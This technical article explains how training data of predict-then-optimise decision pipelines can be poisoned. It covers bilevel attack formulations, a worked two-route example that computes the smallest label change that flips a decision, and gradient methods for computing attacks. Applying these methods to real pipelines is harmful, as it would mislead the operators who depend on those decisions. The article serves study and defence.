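# Data poisoning of predict-then-optimise pipelines

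## Pipelines that predict and then optimise, and how their training data can be poisoned

Many organisations make decisions with a predict-then-optimise pipeline. A statistical model predicts an unknown quantity, such as tomorrow's demand or the travel time on a road, and an optimisation program then chooses the best action for the predicted value. The model learns from past records, so anyone who can alter those records has some influence over the chosen actions. Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data so that the trained system behaves as the attacker wants. Most research on it concerns classifiers, such as image recognisers and spam filters, where the attacker wants a wrong label. Far less research covers predict-then-optimise pipelines. Kinsey (2024), in *Limitations of Data-Based Decision Making*, knew of only one paper on attacking them directly, which Kinsey and three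 co-authors had published in 2022.

Vehicle routing shows the parts of such a pipeline. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, describe a company that solves a routing problem several times a day. A trained model predicts the travel time on every road from the current traffic, the weather, the hour and the holiday calendar, and a solver then finds a near-optimal route. These inputs are the features, u, and the true travel times are the unknown parameter, θ. The predictor is a function g with adjustable weights w, and it outputs the prediction θ̂ = g(u, w). The optimiser searches for the feasible decision x with the lowest cost f(x, θ̂) and returns x\*(θ̂), here a route. The cost of a route is the sum of the travel times on its roads, so the problem is linear. In linear problems, c is the true cost vector, ĉ is its prediction, and the cost of decision x is cᵀx.

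### Two ways to train the predictor

The training data consist of n past records (uᵢ, θᵢ). Each pairs the features of one occasion with the parameter that later came to light, which is the record's label. A two-stage pipeline trains its predictor for accuracy alone, usually by least squares:

min over w of (1/n) Σᵢ ‖g(uᵢ, w) − θᵢ‖²

The optimiser has no part in this and comes in only once training is over. Decision-focused learning trains the predictor end to end, on the quality of the decisions to which its predictions lead:

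min over w of (1/n) Σᵢ [ f(x\*(g(uᵢ, w)), θᵢ) − f(x\*(θᵢ), θᵢ) ]

The quantity in brackets is the regret, which is the true cost of the decision taken minus the true cost of the best possible decision. When the records contain θᵢ in full, the second term does not depend on w, so minimising average regret is the same as minimising the average true cost of the decisions. Kinsey treats f as a utility and maximises it, which changes the signs but not the method.

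If predictions were perfect, the choice of loss would not matter, because they would always lead to the best decision. Real predictors make errors, but some errors are harmless. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a knapsack that holds one item. The two available items have true values of 2.5 and 3, so the second is the right choice.

| Predicted values | Squared error | Item chosen | Regret |
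|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 3) | 1 | second | 0 |
| (2.5, 2) | 1 | first | 0.5 |
| (1.5, 4) | 2 | second | 0 |
| (0.5, 3) | 4 | second | 0 |

The first two predictions are equally accurate, yet only one of them costs anything. The least accurate prediction of all costs nothing.

The same thing happens to whole models. Liu's (2026) tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning*, which shares its main title with the survey by Mandi and colleagues, describes a driver choosing between a route that always costs 1 and a route whose cost varies with a single feature. The driver should switch routes when the feature is about 1. A least-squares line fits the data well but puts the switch at 4, because much of its fit is determined by data where one route is clearly better. A line with a much worse fit puts the switch in the right place. Elmachtoub and Grigas give a similar example with 20 records, in which any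 two cost lines that cross between 0.8 and 0.9 achieve zero regret on the training data, even if both lines fit the data badly.

Decision-focused learning therefore helps most when the predictor is too simple to capture the true relationship. Kinsey recounts a study of tuberculosis treatment in which a decision-focused model chose which patients to help. Its predictions were less accurate than those of a two-stage model, but the total benefit of its interventions was 15% higher. When the predictor can represent the true relationship, decision-focused learning may do worse than the two-stage approach. Liu explains that a loss based only on decisions discards much of the information in the records, so learning can be slower than with least squares.

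In a linear problem, each corner of the feasible region is the best decision for a set of cost vectors, called its optimality cone. The decision stays the same while the prediction remains inside one cone, so an attacker has to move the prediction into another. In the knapsack example, the true values lie only about 0.35 from the line on which both items look equally good, so a small shift in the right direction changes the choice. The prediction (0.5, 3) is 2 away from the true values but leaves the choice unchanged. Liu also gives an upper limit on regret, which is the prediction error multiplied by the greatest distance between two feasible decisions. Corrupted training data therefore cannot do harm without causing prediction error, but the harm from a given error depends on whether it carries the prediction across a boundary.

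For the same reason, the size of a change to the data is a poor guide to harm. Liu imagines raising the variable route's cost by 5 wherever the feature is below 1. This changes the data a lot but leaves the best rule for choosing a route unchanged, because the variable route was already the worse one there. A least-squares line fitted to the new data would still move, and so would its switching point.

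### Training through the optimiser

Training by gradient descent needs to know how the loss changes with the weights. For decision-focused learning the chain rule splits this into three factors:

dL/dw = (dL/dx\*) · (dx\*/dθ̂) · (dθ̂/dw)

Standard software computes the first and last factors. The middle factor is the derivative of the optimiser's solution with respect to the prediction, and there is no formula for the solution to differentiate directly. For smooth convex problems, one can instead differentiate the KKT conditions, the equations and inequalities that characterise the solution.

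In a linear programme, the derivative of the solution with respect to the prediction is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it to improve the prediction. The solution stays at one corner while the prediction remains within an optimality cone, and jumps to another corner when the prediction crosses the boundary, where the derivative is undefined. Liu shows that averaging over many possible true costs does not smooth out these jumps, since the expected regret still depends on the prediction only through which corner is chosen.

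One remedy is to smooth the optimisation problem during training. In a method that Mandi and colleagues attribute to Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe, the pipeline adds a quadratic term to the linear cost and minimises ĉᵀx + μ‖x‖². This is the same as finding the feasible point nearest to −ĉ/(2μ), and that point can slide along the faces of the feasible region as ĉ changes. The pipeline drops the extra term after training. A large μ distorts the problem, and a very small one puts −ĉ/(2μ) so far from the feasible region that the nearest feasible point is usually a corner again, with a derivative of zero. Smoothing also doesn't reduce the running time, because the computer must still solve an optimisation problem for every record in every pass through the data.

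Elmachtoub and Grigas took another way and replaced the regret with a loss that is easier to minimise. They start from the regret, cᵀx\*(ĉ) − cᵀx\*(c), and add and subtract 2ĉᵀx\*(ĉ). That leaves a term (c − 2ĉ)ᵀx\*(ĉ), which they replace with its maximum over all feasible decisions, and a term 2ĉᵀx\*(ĉ), in which they put x\*(c) in place of x\*(ĉ). Neither step can lower the total. The result is the SPO+ loss (the initials are those of the paper's title):

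SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over feasible x of {(c − 2ĉ)ᵀx} + 2ĉᵀx\*(c) − cᵀx\*(c)

The SPO+ loss is never below the regret and is convex in ĉ. Its subgradient, 2(x\*(c) − x\*(2ĉ − c)), gives a direction for training and requires one more call to the solver. In the knapsack example, with values entered as negative costs, the harmless prediction (1.5, 3) has an SPO+ loss of 0. The harmful prediction (2.5, 2) has an SPO+ loss of 1.5 and a regret of 0.5. A training step from there lowers the predicted value of the first item and raises that of the second, as it should.

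A convex substitute is useful only if minimising it also reduces the regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that minimising the SPO+ loss does so, given full knowledge of the distribution, when the costs follow a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) added bounds on the excess regret in terms of the excess SPO+ loss. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) still uses this loss because the regret itself is generally not convex. Liu's tutorial lists several newer substitutes and a software library, PyEPO, that implements the common ones. According to the tutorial, most guarantees cover problems with a linear objective and known constraints, where the optimiser needs only a good prediction of the average cost. With a nonlinear objective or uncertain constraints, an average is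 generally not enough, and the computational difficulties keep plain least squares attractive in practice.

These results all assume clean records from a fixed distribution, so they do not cover poisoning, which breaks that assumption.

### What an attacker can change, and with what knowledge

Poisoning takes place before or during training. The attacker alters the training records, which changes the learned weights and so affects every later decision, including decisions on honest inputs. A test-time attack, often called evasion, changes the input to a trained system and leaves its training data and weights unchanged. If ε is the attacker's perturbation, a test-time attack produces the decision x\*(g(u + ε, w)), while poisoning produces x\*(g(u, w(ε))), where w(ε) are the weights learned from the corrupted data. The attacks in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (Farhat, 2023)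 are test-time attacks, so they show how sensitive a trained model is to its input but not how easily someone could have corrupted its training. Random noise in the records differs from both kinds of attack because nobody chose it to do damage.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort poisoning attacks by whether they alter only the labels, only the features, or both, which includes inserting invented records. In a classifier a false label is a wrong category, but in a routing pipeline the label is a list of travel times, and an attacker can shift each of them slightly. Least squares treats the label as the target for the prediction, while decision-focused learning uses it to evaluate the resulting decision. A small change to the label has a gradual effect on that evaluation. The regret can jump as the prediction changes, but Liu shows that for a fixed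 prediction it varies continuously with the true cost.

Any claim about an attack depends on the attack budget, the limit on how many training records the attacker may change, or by how much. Kinsey lets the attacker change the features of every record, provided that each perturbation εᵢ stays between a lower and an upper bound. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025), a theoretical paper on attacks against a single test case, sets a budget η between 0 and 1, the share of the sample the attacker may corrupt. The two budgets suit different attackers, and a result under one is weak evidence about the other. Someone who controls a data feed can make small changes to every record, whereas one dishonest contributor among thousands has complete control over a few records.

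Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, as Zhao and colleagues define it, the attacker knows the model's architecture, its parameters and the training data. Attackers rarely know this much in practice, and the white-box attack serves as a worst case. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and watch the outputs, while a grey-box attacker also knows something about the model or data, perhaps the architecture or part of the training set. In a transfer attack, someone with limited knowledge trains a substitute model, computes poisoned data against it and uses those data on the real system. In a predict-then-optimise pipeline, the attacker also has to find out the optimisation problem. The road map is public, but a carrier's delivery windows or a fund's risk limit may not be, and without them an attacker cannot tell which prediction errors would change the decision.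 The attacker's calculation has to include both the training and the optimiser, one nested inside the other.

An attacker could tamper with training data at its source. Zhao and colleagues point to open datasets, material scraped from the web and third-party data vendors, and *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) lists government databases and human contributors among the usual sources of training data. Pipelines of the kind that Elmachtoub and Grigas describe draw on several of these. Their routing example can take in live data from Google Maps and Waze, and their portfolio example uses past returns, news and social media. Crowd reports look like the easiest of these to falsify, since the public submits them. If the operator stores the reports and later retrains on them, a false report can serve first as a test-time attack and then as poisoned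 training data. Falsifying roadside sensor data requires access to the device or its connection. To alter a public price history, the attacker would have to trade in order to move the recorded price, or tamper with a copy that a vendor distributes. These are possible points of entry, not recorded attacks on working pipelines.

An attacker sometimes needs no access to the pipeline, because the training data records the attacker's own behaviour. Kinsey describes systems that plan ranger patrols from records of past poaching. A poacher who knows that rangers are collecting data can behave differently during that period, then exploit the resulting patrols. The records are accurate, so checking them for errors would not reveal the manipulation. The attack is limited because one poacher can make only so many raids and cannot change what other poachers do.

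## How an attacker chooses corrupted data to change a decision

An attacker who wants to change a decision has to work backwards through the pipeline. The attacker must find predictions that would make the optimiser choose differently, then model weights that would give those predictions, and then training data that would produce those weights. In a very small pipeline, this can be done by hand.

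### An example with two routes

A carrier sends a lorry each day by route A, which always costs 10, or by route B, whose cost depends on a single feature u. The pipeline predicts B's cost as w·u, fitting w by least squares to four records of (u, cost): (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8). All four satisfy cost = 2u exactly, so w = 2. When u = 4.8, the pipeline correctly predicts that B will cost 9.6, so it chooses B.

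For a line through the origin, the least-squares slope is Σuᵢyᵢ / Σuᵢ², where yᵢ is the recorded cost, and here the denominator is 30. If an attacker raises the last label by δ, the slope becomes 2 + 4δ/30 and the prediction at u = 4.8 becomes 9.6 + 0.64δ. Once δ exceeds 0.625, the prediction is above 10 and the pipeline switches to A. The carrier then pays 10 instead of 9.6, a regret of 0.4. The other labels have less leverage:

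| Label altered | Rise in the prediction per unit added | Addition needed to switch to A |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.16 | more than 2.5 |
| (2, 4) | 0.32 | more than 1.25 |
| (3, 6) | 0.48 | more than 0.83 |
| (4, 8) | 0.64 | more than 0.625 |

The attacker can also change the decision by altering every label slightly, either adding just over 0.25 to each or raising each by about 4.2%. The 4.2% increase might pass for an ordinary rise in prices.

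Altering features is less straightforward because a larger change to the data can be a weaker attack, even with one feature and four records. Lowering the last feature from 4 to just under 3.69 also makes the pipeline choose A. Lowering it further steepens the line until the slope peaks at about 2.46, when the feature is near 1.6. The slope then falls, and it returns to 2 when the feature is zero, because a record with a feature of zero has no influence on a line through the origin.

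### The general formulation

Kinsey, Wong and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploration of Poisoning Attacks on Data-Based Decision Making*, introduced the attack on predict-then-optimise pipelines, and Kinsey sets out the formulation in full. The attacker picks a target, which is a future occasion with features u_target and true parameter θ_target. For a two-stage pipeline, the attacker then solves this problem, in which f is a utility that the optimiser maximises:

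min over ε of L_adv(x\*, θ_target), subject to

x\* ∈ argmax over x ∈ X of f(x, g(u_target, w\*))

w\* ∈ argmin over w of L(D_poison, w)

D_poison = {(u₁ + ε₁, θ₁), …, (uₙ + εₙ, θₙ)}

lbᵢ ≤ εᵢ ≤ ubᵢ for every record i

Read from the bottom up, the constraints follow the order of events. The last line is the attack budget. The line above it builds the poisoned training set, which has altered features and the original labels. Training then finds weights w\* that minimise the ordinary training loss L, such as mean squared error, on those data. The optimiser receives the prediction for the target and picks a decision x\* with the highest predicted utility from the feasible set X, which Kinsey describes by fixed linear constraints Ax ≤ b. Finally, the attacker's loss L_adv scores that decision.

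This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation problem has others among its constraints. The attacker controls only ε and must anticipate how it will change the trained model and the optimiser's decision.

Kinsey considers two goals. An attacker who wants to do damage minimises the true utility of the decision, L_adv = f(x\*, θ_target). An attacker who wants a particular decision, x_goal, can instead minimise the squared distance ‖x\* − x_goal‖², which is zero when the attack succeeds. Both goals require knowledge of the pipeline. To force a particular decision, the attacker otherwise needs only the target's features. To compute the true utility, the attacker also needs θ_target, which usually lies in the future, so the attacker would have to predict it too.

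The same formulation covers several targets if the attacker adds up their losses. It also covers attacks on labels, as in the two-route example, if the attacker adds a perturbation αᵢ to each θᵢ. The constraints don't limit how the attack changes decisions on other occasions. In the example, the clean pipeline switches from B to A at u = 5, and the smallest successful attack moves that point to just below 4.8. Decisions change only in this narrow interval, so the attack is hard to notice. An attacker with many features and a larger budget might cause visible changes elsewhere, and would have to add a penalty to L_adv to discourage them.

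For decision-focused learning, the training constraint becomes:

w\* ∈ argmin over w of −(1/n) Σᵢ f(x\*(θ̂ᵢ), θᵢ)

where x\*(θ̂ᵢ) ∈ argmax over x ∈ X of f(x, θ̂ᵢ), and θ̂ᵢ = g(uᵢ + εᵢ, w)

Training now requires solving an optimisation problem for every record at each step, in addition to the one for the target. With 250 records and 100 training steps, testing one candidate ε takes 25,000 solver calls during training, whereas a two-stage pipeline needs none during training and one afterwards. Each record also affects the weights less directly, because changing it alters a prediction, which may alter a decision, which alters the loss that determines the weights for every record.

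Kinsey also formulates the attack for a simpler design, a neural network that outputs the decision directly, so that x\* = g(u_target, w\*). A special layer keeps the output within the constraints. Neither training nor the final decision uses the pipeline's optimiser, so in theory this is the easiest of the three designs to attack. Kinsey included it as a substitute model to test whether poisoned data computed against it would transfer to the other two.

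### When a wrong prediction changes the decision

From here on, f is again a cost that the optimiser minimises. In a linear problem, the optimality cone of a corner v contains every cost vector c for which cᵀv ≤ cᵀv′ at every other corner v′. These cones determine how far the attacker has to move the prediction to change the decision. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2026) uses them to study corrupted training labels. It does not compute an optimal attack, but the cones depend only on the feasible region, so the same geometry applies to a deliberate attacker.

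The distance from a prediction ĉ in the cone of v to the boundary with a neighbouring corner v′ is ĉᵀ(v′ − v) / ‖v′ − v‖. In the two-route example, ĉ = (10, 9.6) and the corners are (1, 0) for route A and (0, 1) for route B, so the distance is 0.4/√2, or about 0.28. The attacker cannot take this shortest path because it also requires lowering the prediction for A, whose cost is fixed. Reaching the boundary by moving B's prediction alone requires raising it by 0.4.

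The upper limit on regret that Liu gives has a short proof. Since x\*(ĉ) is the cheapest decision under the predicted costs, ĉᵀx\*(c) − ĉᵀx\*(ĉ) cannot be negative, and adding it to the regret cannot make the total smaller:

cᵀx\*(ĉ) − cᵀx\*(c) ≤ cᵀx\*(ĉ) − cᵀx\*(c) + ĉᵀx\*(c) − ĉᵀx\*(ĉ)

The right-hand side equals (c − ĉ)ᵀ(x\*(ĉ) − x\*(c)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product is at most the length of the first vector times the length of the second, and the second cannot be longer than the diameter of the feasible set, the greatest distance between two feasible decisions. Therefore:

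regret ≤ ‖ĉ − c‖ × diameter

In the example, the smallest successful attack causes a prediction error of just over 0.4. The diameter is √2, so the regret can be at most about 0.57. The actual regret is 0.4.

If an attack moves the prediction by Δ, the total error is at most the model's original error plus ‖Δ‖. A small push can therefore cause only a small regret if the model is accurate, but it can cause a large one if the model is inaccurate. Suppose B's true cost on the target day were 6, while the model still predicted 9.6. This error does no harm by itself, because B is the right choice either way. But the attacker's push of 0.4 then causes a regret of 4, since the carrier pays 10 instead of 6. Most of the error behind this regret is the model's original error of 3.6.

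Small errors matter even less when averaged over many occasions. *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) proves that when costs vary smoothly from one occasion to the next, the average regret from a small prediction error grows with the square of the error. An error of size t changes the decision only if the true costs lie within about t of a boundary where the best decision changes, and each wrong decision adds regret proportional to t, so the average regret is proportional to t². It also depends on how often costs fall near a boundary, how far apart the two decisions are, and how much of the error points across the boundary instead of along it. In simulations on a triangle, a pentagon and a cube, the fitted exponent was between 1.98 and 2.02. The theorem covers prediction errors of any origin and does not model an attacker.

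The two-route example behaves the same way. If u is spread evenly between 0 and 10, the attack that moves the switching point from 5 to 4.8 raises the average cost by 0.004 a day. Moving it to 4.6 requires about twice as large a change to the last label and raises the average cost by 0.016 a day, four times as much.

This is reassuring for an operator with an accurate model who cares about average cost, but less so if the attacker wants one particular decision. A thief waiting on route A gains a whole lorryload from a change that adds only 0.4 to the carrier's travel cost, and the pipeline's cost function doesn't include theft. The attacker can also choose the day. Attacks are easiest when the two routes cost nearly the same, which is also when the regret measured by the pipeline is smallest. Regret is therefore a poor measure of how much an attacker gains.

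### Ties between equally good solutions

In the example, raising the last label by exactly 0.625 gives both routes a predicted cost of 10. The attack then succeeds only if the solver breaks the tie in the attacker's favour. Exact ties are rare in uncorrupted data, but an attacker who looks for the smallest change that alters the decision will bring the predicted costs close to a tie.

The literature on bilevel problems has two conventions for such cases. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) describes them in terms of a leader, who moves first, and a follower, who responds. Under the optimistic convention, the follower picks whichever of its best responses suits the leader most, and under the pessimistic convention it picks the one that suits the leader least. The attacker is the leader here, so "optimistic" means good for the attacker.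 Under the optimistic convention, 0.625 is the smallest successful change. Under the pessimistic convention there is no smallest one, since any change above 0.625 works but 0.625 itself does not. Kinsey's constraints require only that x\* and w\* belong to the sets of best solutions, which corresponds most naturally to the optimistic convention.

Ties among weights can matter much more than ties among decisions. Suppose the carrier trained the same one-weight model on regret instead of squared error. In all four records B costs less than 10, so any slope below 2.5 leads to the right choice every time and has zero training regret. At u = 4.8, slopes below about 2.08 lead to B, and slopes between 2.08 and 2.5 lead to A. Under the optimistic convention the attacker therefore gets route A without changing anything. Under the pessimistic convention the attacker has to raise the last label by more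 than 2, so that A becomes the right choice in that record and only slopes above 2.5 have zero regret. The least-squares threshold of 0.625 lies between these two changes of 0 and 2. The result in practice depends on where training starts and how it proceeds, and the formulation leaves both out.

The choice of convention also affects how hard the problem is. According to *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025), the optimistic version reduces to a single-level problem if the lower level is convex and sufficiently regular. The pessimistic version is in effect a three-level problem, because each move by the leader requires finding the worst of the follower's best responses. *Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems* (2020) reports that the pessimistic problem remains NP-hard even when the optimistic solution is known. The paper also considers followers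 who may choose any response within a tolerance of the best. This describes neural networks well, because their training usually stops before reaching an exact minimum.

### Why the problem is hard in general

Even without ties, the attacker searches a region made up of many pieces. Sugishita and Carvalho show that if both levels are linear programmes, the points at which the follower responds optimally form a union of polyhedra, with up to one polyhedron for each pattern of binding and non-binding constraints. Thirty constraints allow about a billion patterns. On any one polyhedron the leader's problem is an ordinary linear programme, but a method that searches only nearby polyhedra can miss a better solution elsewhere.

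Robert Jeroslow first showed that bilevel linear programming is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows polynomially with its size. Sugishita and Carvalho proved that this remains true when the leader controls a single number between 0 and 1. In their proof, the follower's problem decodes that number's base-3 digits as a long list of yes-or-no choices, so one variable can encode a whole logical puzzle. Even checking whether a solution is optimal is hard in this setting, although an algorithm can find a locally optimal solution in polynomial time. The problem becomes tractable when the number of the follower's variables or constraints is fixed.

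Restricting a poisoning attacker to one entry in one record does not by itself make the best attack easy to compute. The hardness results behind this are worst-case and cover linear programmes at both levels, so they do not show that a typical pipeline is hard to attack. An attacker also rarely needs the best possible attack.

### What can be solved exactly

An attack is easy to compute when the predictor is linear and trained by least squares, and the attacker alters only labels. The predicted costs for the target are then a linear function of the alterations. The attacker succeeds when the prediction lies in the optimality cone of the desired decision, which is defined by linear inequalities. If the change to each label is bounded, finding a successful attack is therefore a linear programme, and minimising the sum of squared changes is a convex quadratic problem. In the two-route example,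 the solution to the quadratic problem raises each label in proportion to its feature, by about 0.08, 0.17, 0.25 and 0.33. An attacker who wants the greatest regret, instead of a particular decision, would have to repeat the calculation for every corner, and a road network can have an enormous number of routes.

Exact solutions are rare when the attacker can choose features. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) examines a regression line that predicts the position of a key in a sorted index. The attacker inserts false keys to make the line fit badly. For a single false key, the paper proves that the best position is always directly next to an existing key. As the false key moves between two neighbouring keys, the error never rises and then falls, so its maximum is at one end of the gap. For two false keys, choosing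 the best first key and then the best second key does not always give the best pair. In the paper's example, this procedure inserts 12 and then 10, while the best pair is 37 and 38.

In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt tried to find provably optimal attacks on logistic regression, a common classifier. Their attacker adds a fixed number of records with preset labels and chooses the records' features to maximise the classifier's loss on the clean training data. Training penalises large weights, which makes the training loss strongly convex. Exactly one set of weights therefore minimises this loss, and one can replace the inner training problem with the condition that the loss's gradient is zero.

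That condition contains the S-shaped logistic function, which global solvers handle badly. The reformulation replaces each of the function's values with a new variable and adds one convex inequality that holds only if all the new variables have the correct values. A further change of variables makes the gradient condition linear. The only non-convex parts left are products of two variables, and the range of each variable has derived limits. A solver can then divide these ranges into smaller and smaller boxes and calculate how strong an attack each box could contain.

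The experiments used eight datasets with between 214 and 4,601 observations, 30% of which were for training. The attacker added records equal to between 5% and 20% of the training set. The first set of tests used a local solver with five random starts, which does not guarantee the best attack. It still lowered test accuracy by up to 0.29, on a dataset of genuine and forged banknotes. Adding 5% more records lowered accuracy by 0.26 on a spam dataset and by 0.014 on breast-cancer data. These attacks took less than a second on average, except on the spam data.

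Proving that an attack is the best possible was much harder. Costa and colleagues compared the new formulation with the direct one, each with two sets of limits on the variables, in 128 one-hour runs, none of which proved optimality. With the new formulation, the solver could show only that the best possible attack's loss was at most 4.2% to 78.3% higher than that of the best attack found, depending on the dataset and budget. With the direct formulation, the range was 4.2% to 227%. The researchers also cite earlier work on ridge regression with categorical features, in which only toy examples could be solved to global optimality. A defender whose model withstands a local search therefore has only weak evidence that no stronger attack exists.

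Solla and Royset (2026), in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, handle a wider class of predictors but do not guarantee finding the best attack. Their method allows convex training losses with kinks, such as the absolute values that some regressions use to set unimportant weights to zero. It smooths the kinks and adds a small quadratic term so that the inner problem has a single solution, then shrinks both changes towards zero. Under certain conditions, the results converge to stationary points, where no small change to the data improves the attack to first order.

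In one test, the attacker poisoned the labels of an elastic-net regression, which penalises both the absolute values and the squares of the weights. The model had 50 features and 100 training records, and the attacker could change the labels by a total of about 3% of their magnitude. Over five generated datasets, the average error on the validation data, which the attacker was trying to increase, rose from 8.48 to about 17. The best of 2,000 random perturbations raised it only to 11.3. The error on separate test data reached about 13.4, so the damage extended beyond the validation data. A version of the method that examines 5 gradients per step instead of 101 did equally well and took 2.9 seconds instead of 34.3.

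Both papers study deliberate poisoning, but their attackers maximise prediction loss, and no optimiser acts on the predictions. The attack that most increases prediction loss can leave a given decision unchanged. If the attacker in the two-route example lowers the last label by 4, the prediction at u = 4.8 falls to 7.04, an error of 2.56, and the pipeline still chooses B. Raising the label by 0.63 causes less than a sixth of that error but changes the route.

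Adding the decision to such methods looks feasible for a two-stage pipeline with a linear predictor and a linear decision problem, because the condition that the prediction lies in the desired cone is linear in the weights. Decision-focused learning is harder because both methods need a convex training problem, and regret is generally not convex in the weights. Pipelines trained on the SPO+ loss may be an exception, since that loss is convex when the predictor is linear.

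## Computing an attack on a two-stage pipeline

When the predictor is a neural network, no formula gives the trained weights, and an attacker cannot replace the training problem with a convex one. The attacker can still improve the corrupted data in small steps, as Kinsey does with projected gradient descent. At each step, the attacker computes how the attack loss changes with each entry of the training data, shifts every entry slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves any entry that exceeds the attack budget back to the limit. This method and the related ones below are for deliberate poisoning. From here on, f is again a utility that the optimiser maximises.

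The chain rule splits the gradient into four factors, where θ̂ is the prediction for the target:

dL_adv/dε = (dL_adv/dx\*) · (dx\*/dθ̂) · (dθ̂/dw\*) · (dw\*/dε)

Two of these factors are easy to compute. The attacker chose L_adv, so its derivative is known; for the loss ‖x\* − x_goal‖², it is 2(x\* − x_goal)ᵀ. The third factor is the derivative of the network's output with respect to its weights, which ordinary back-propagation computes. The other two are harder because x\* and w\* are solutions of optimisation problems, with no formula to differentiate. Kinsey gets the derivative of x\* from the optimality conditions of the decision problem, which is convex. Neural-network training is not convex, so Kinsey differentiates the training steps to get the derivative of w\*.

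### How the decision moves with the prediction

The optimiser maximises f(x, θ̂) subject to Ax ≤ b. For this to be a convex problem, f has to be concave in x (the dissertation says "convex", which would be right for a cost). Each constraint j has a multiplier λⱼ, which measures how much utility the optimiser would gain if that constraint were slightly looser. At the best decision, the KKT conditions hold:

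∇ₓf(x\*, θ̂) − Aᵀλ = 0

λⱼ(Aⱼx\* − bⱼ) = 0 for every constraint j

Ax\* ≤ b and λ ≥ 0

If the prediction changes slightly, x\* and λ must change so that the two equations still hold. Differentiating both equations with respect to θ̂ gives a linear system for the unknown derivatives:

−∇²ₓₓf · dx\*/dθ̂ + Aᵀ · dλ/dθ̂ = ∇²ₓθf

diag(λ)A · dx\*/dθ̂ + diag(Ax\* − b) · dλ/dθ̂ = 0

Here diag(v) is the matrix with v on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second line means that a constraint with slack keeps a multiplier of zero, and a binding constraint with a positive multiplier stays binding. The decision can therefore move along such a binding constraint but not off it.

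Kinsey's printed version of this system lacks the minus sign before ∇²ₓₓf. If every binding constraint has a positive multiplier, the omission reverses the sign of dx\*/dθ̂, so an attacker who used the printed formula would change the data in the wrong direction. The error probably did not affect the experiments, because Kinsey left this step to Qpth, a library that differentiates quadratic programmes.

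The quadratic objective f(x, θ̂) = θ̂ᵀx − ½xᵀQx, with Q positive definite, provides an easy check of the sign. Without constraints, the best decision is x\* = Q⁻¹θ̂, so its derivative with respect to θ̂ is Q⁻¹. The system above gives the same answer, since −∇²ₓₓf is Q and ∇²ₓθf is the identity matrix, while the printed version would give −Q⁻¹. Kinsey uses this objective for synthetic experiments and notes that it can also represent shortest-path, maximum-flow and matching problems.

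The technique comes from research on training rather than attacks. *DF2* (2023) describes OptNet, a 2017 method by Amos and Kolter that differentiates the KKT conditions of problems with quadratic objectives. *Smart Predict-and-Optimize for Hard Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019) credits Donti, Amos and Kolter with using this idea to differentiate decisions with respect to predictions. *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (2018) extended it to combinatorial problems.

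The two-route problem is linear, so the derivative of its decision is zero wherever it exists. To get a nonzero derivative, the attacker can smooth a private copy of the problem, as some pipelines do in training. Suppose the carrier could split its load into shares x_A and x_B that add up to at least 1, and the attacker adds x_A² + x_B² to the cost. At predicted costs of 10 and 9.6, the best split is 0.4 on route A and 0.6 on route B. The KKT system then shows that x_B falls by 0.25 for each unit added to B's predicted cost. Because the split is even exactly when the two predicted costs are equal, pushing x_B below one half in the smoothed copy also changes the real decision.

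Smoothing does not always produce a usable gradient. If B's predicted cost were 7, the smoothed copy would send the whole load by B, and a small rise in the prediction would change nothing, so the attacker's gradient would be zero even though a larger change to the data could still succeed. Doubling the quadratic term would help here, because the smoothed copy would then send 0.125 of the load by A and 0.875 by B, and this split would respond to small changes. At a predicted cost of exactly 8, x_A has just reached zero and the multiplier on its constraint is also zero, which makes the linear system singular. The derivative does not exist at this point, because the split responds to a rise in the prediction but not to a fall.

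### How the weights move with the data

For the last factor, Kinsey uses a meta-gradient, the derivative of the trained weights with respect to the training data, computed through the training steps. Gradient descent with step size η updates the weights by

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − η∇_wL(wₜ₋₁, ε)

The perturbation ε affects wₜ in two ways. It changes the loss at the current step, and it has already changed wₜ₋₁ through the earlier steps. Differentiating the update gives

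dwₜ/dε = (I − ηHₜ₋₁) · dwₜ₋₁/dε − ηMₜ₋₁

where H is the second derivative of the training loss with respect to the weights, and M is its mixed derivative with respect to the weights and the data. The starting weights do not depend on the data, so dw₀/dε = 0. After T steps, the attacker uses dw_T/dε as an estimate of dw\*/dε.

The carrier's four records, (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8), show how accurate this estimate is. The model predicts w·u and is trained on mean squared error, so H = 15. For the last feature, M = 4w − 4. With a step size of 0.05, each step multiplies the previous derivative by 1 − 0.05 × 15 = 0.25 and then subtracts 0.05M. The table compares a run that starts at the optimum, w = 2, with one that starts at w = 0.

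| Training steps | Derivative of w, start at w = 2 | Derivative of w, start at w = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| 3 | −0.2625 | −0.1875 |
| 4 | −0.2656 | −0.2406 |
| 5 | −0.2664 | −0.2586 |
| Exact value | −4/15 ≈ −0.2667 | −4/15 ≈ −0.2667 |

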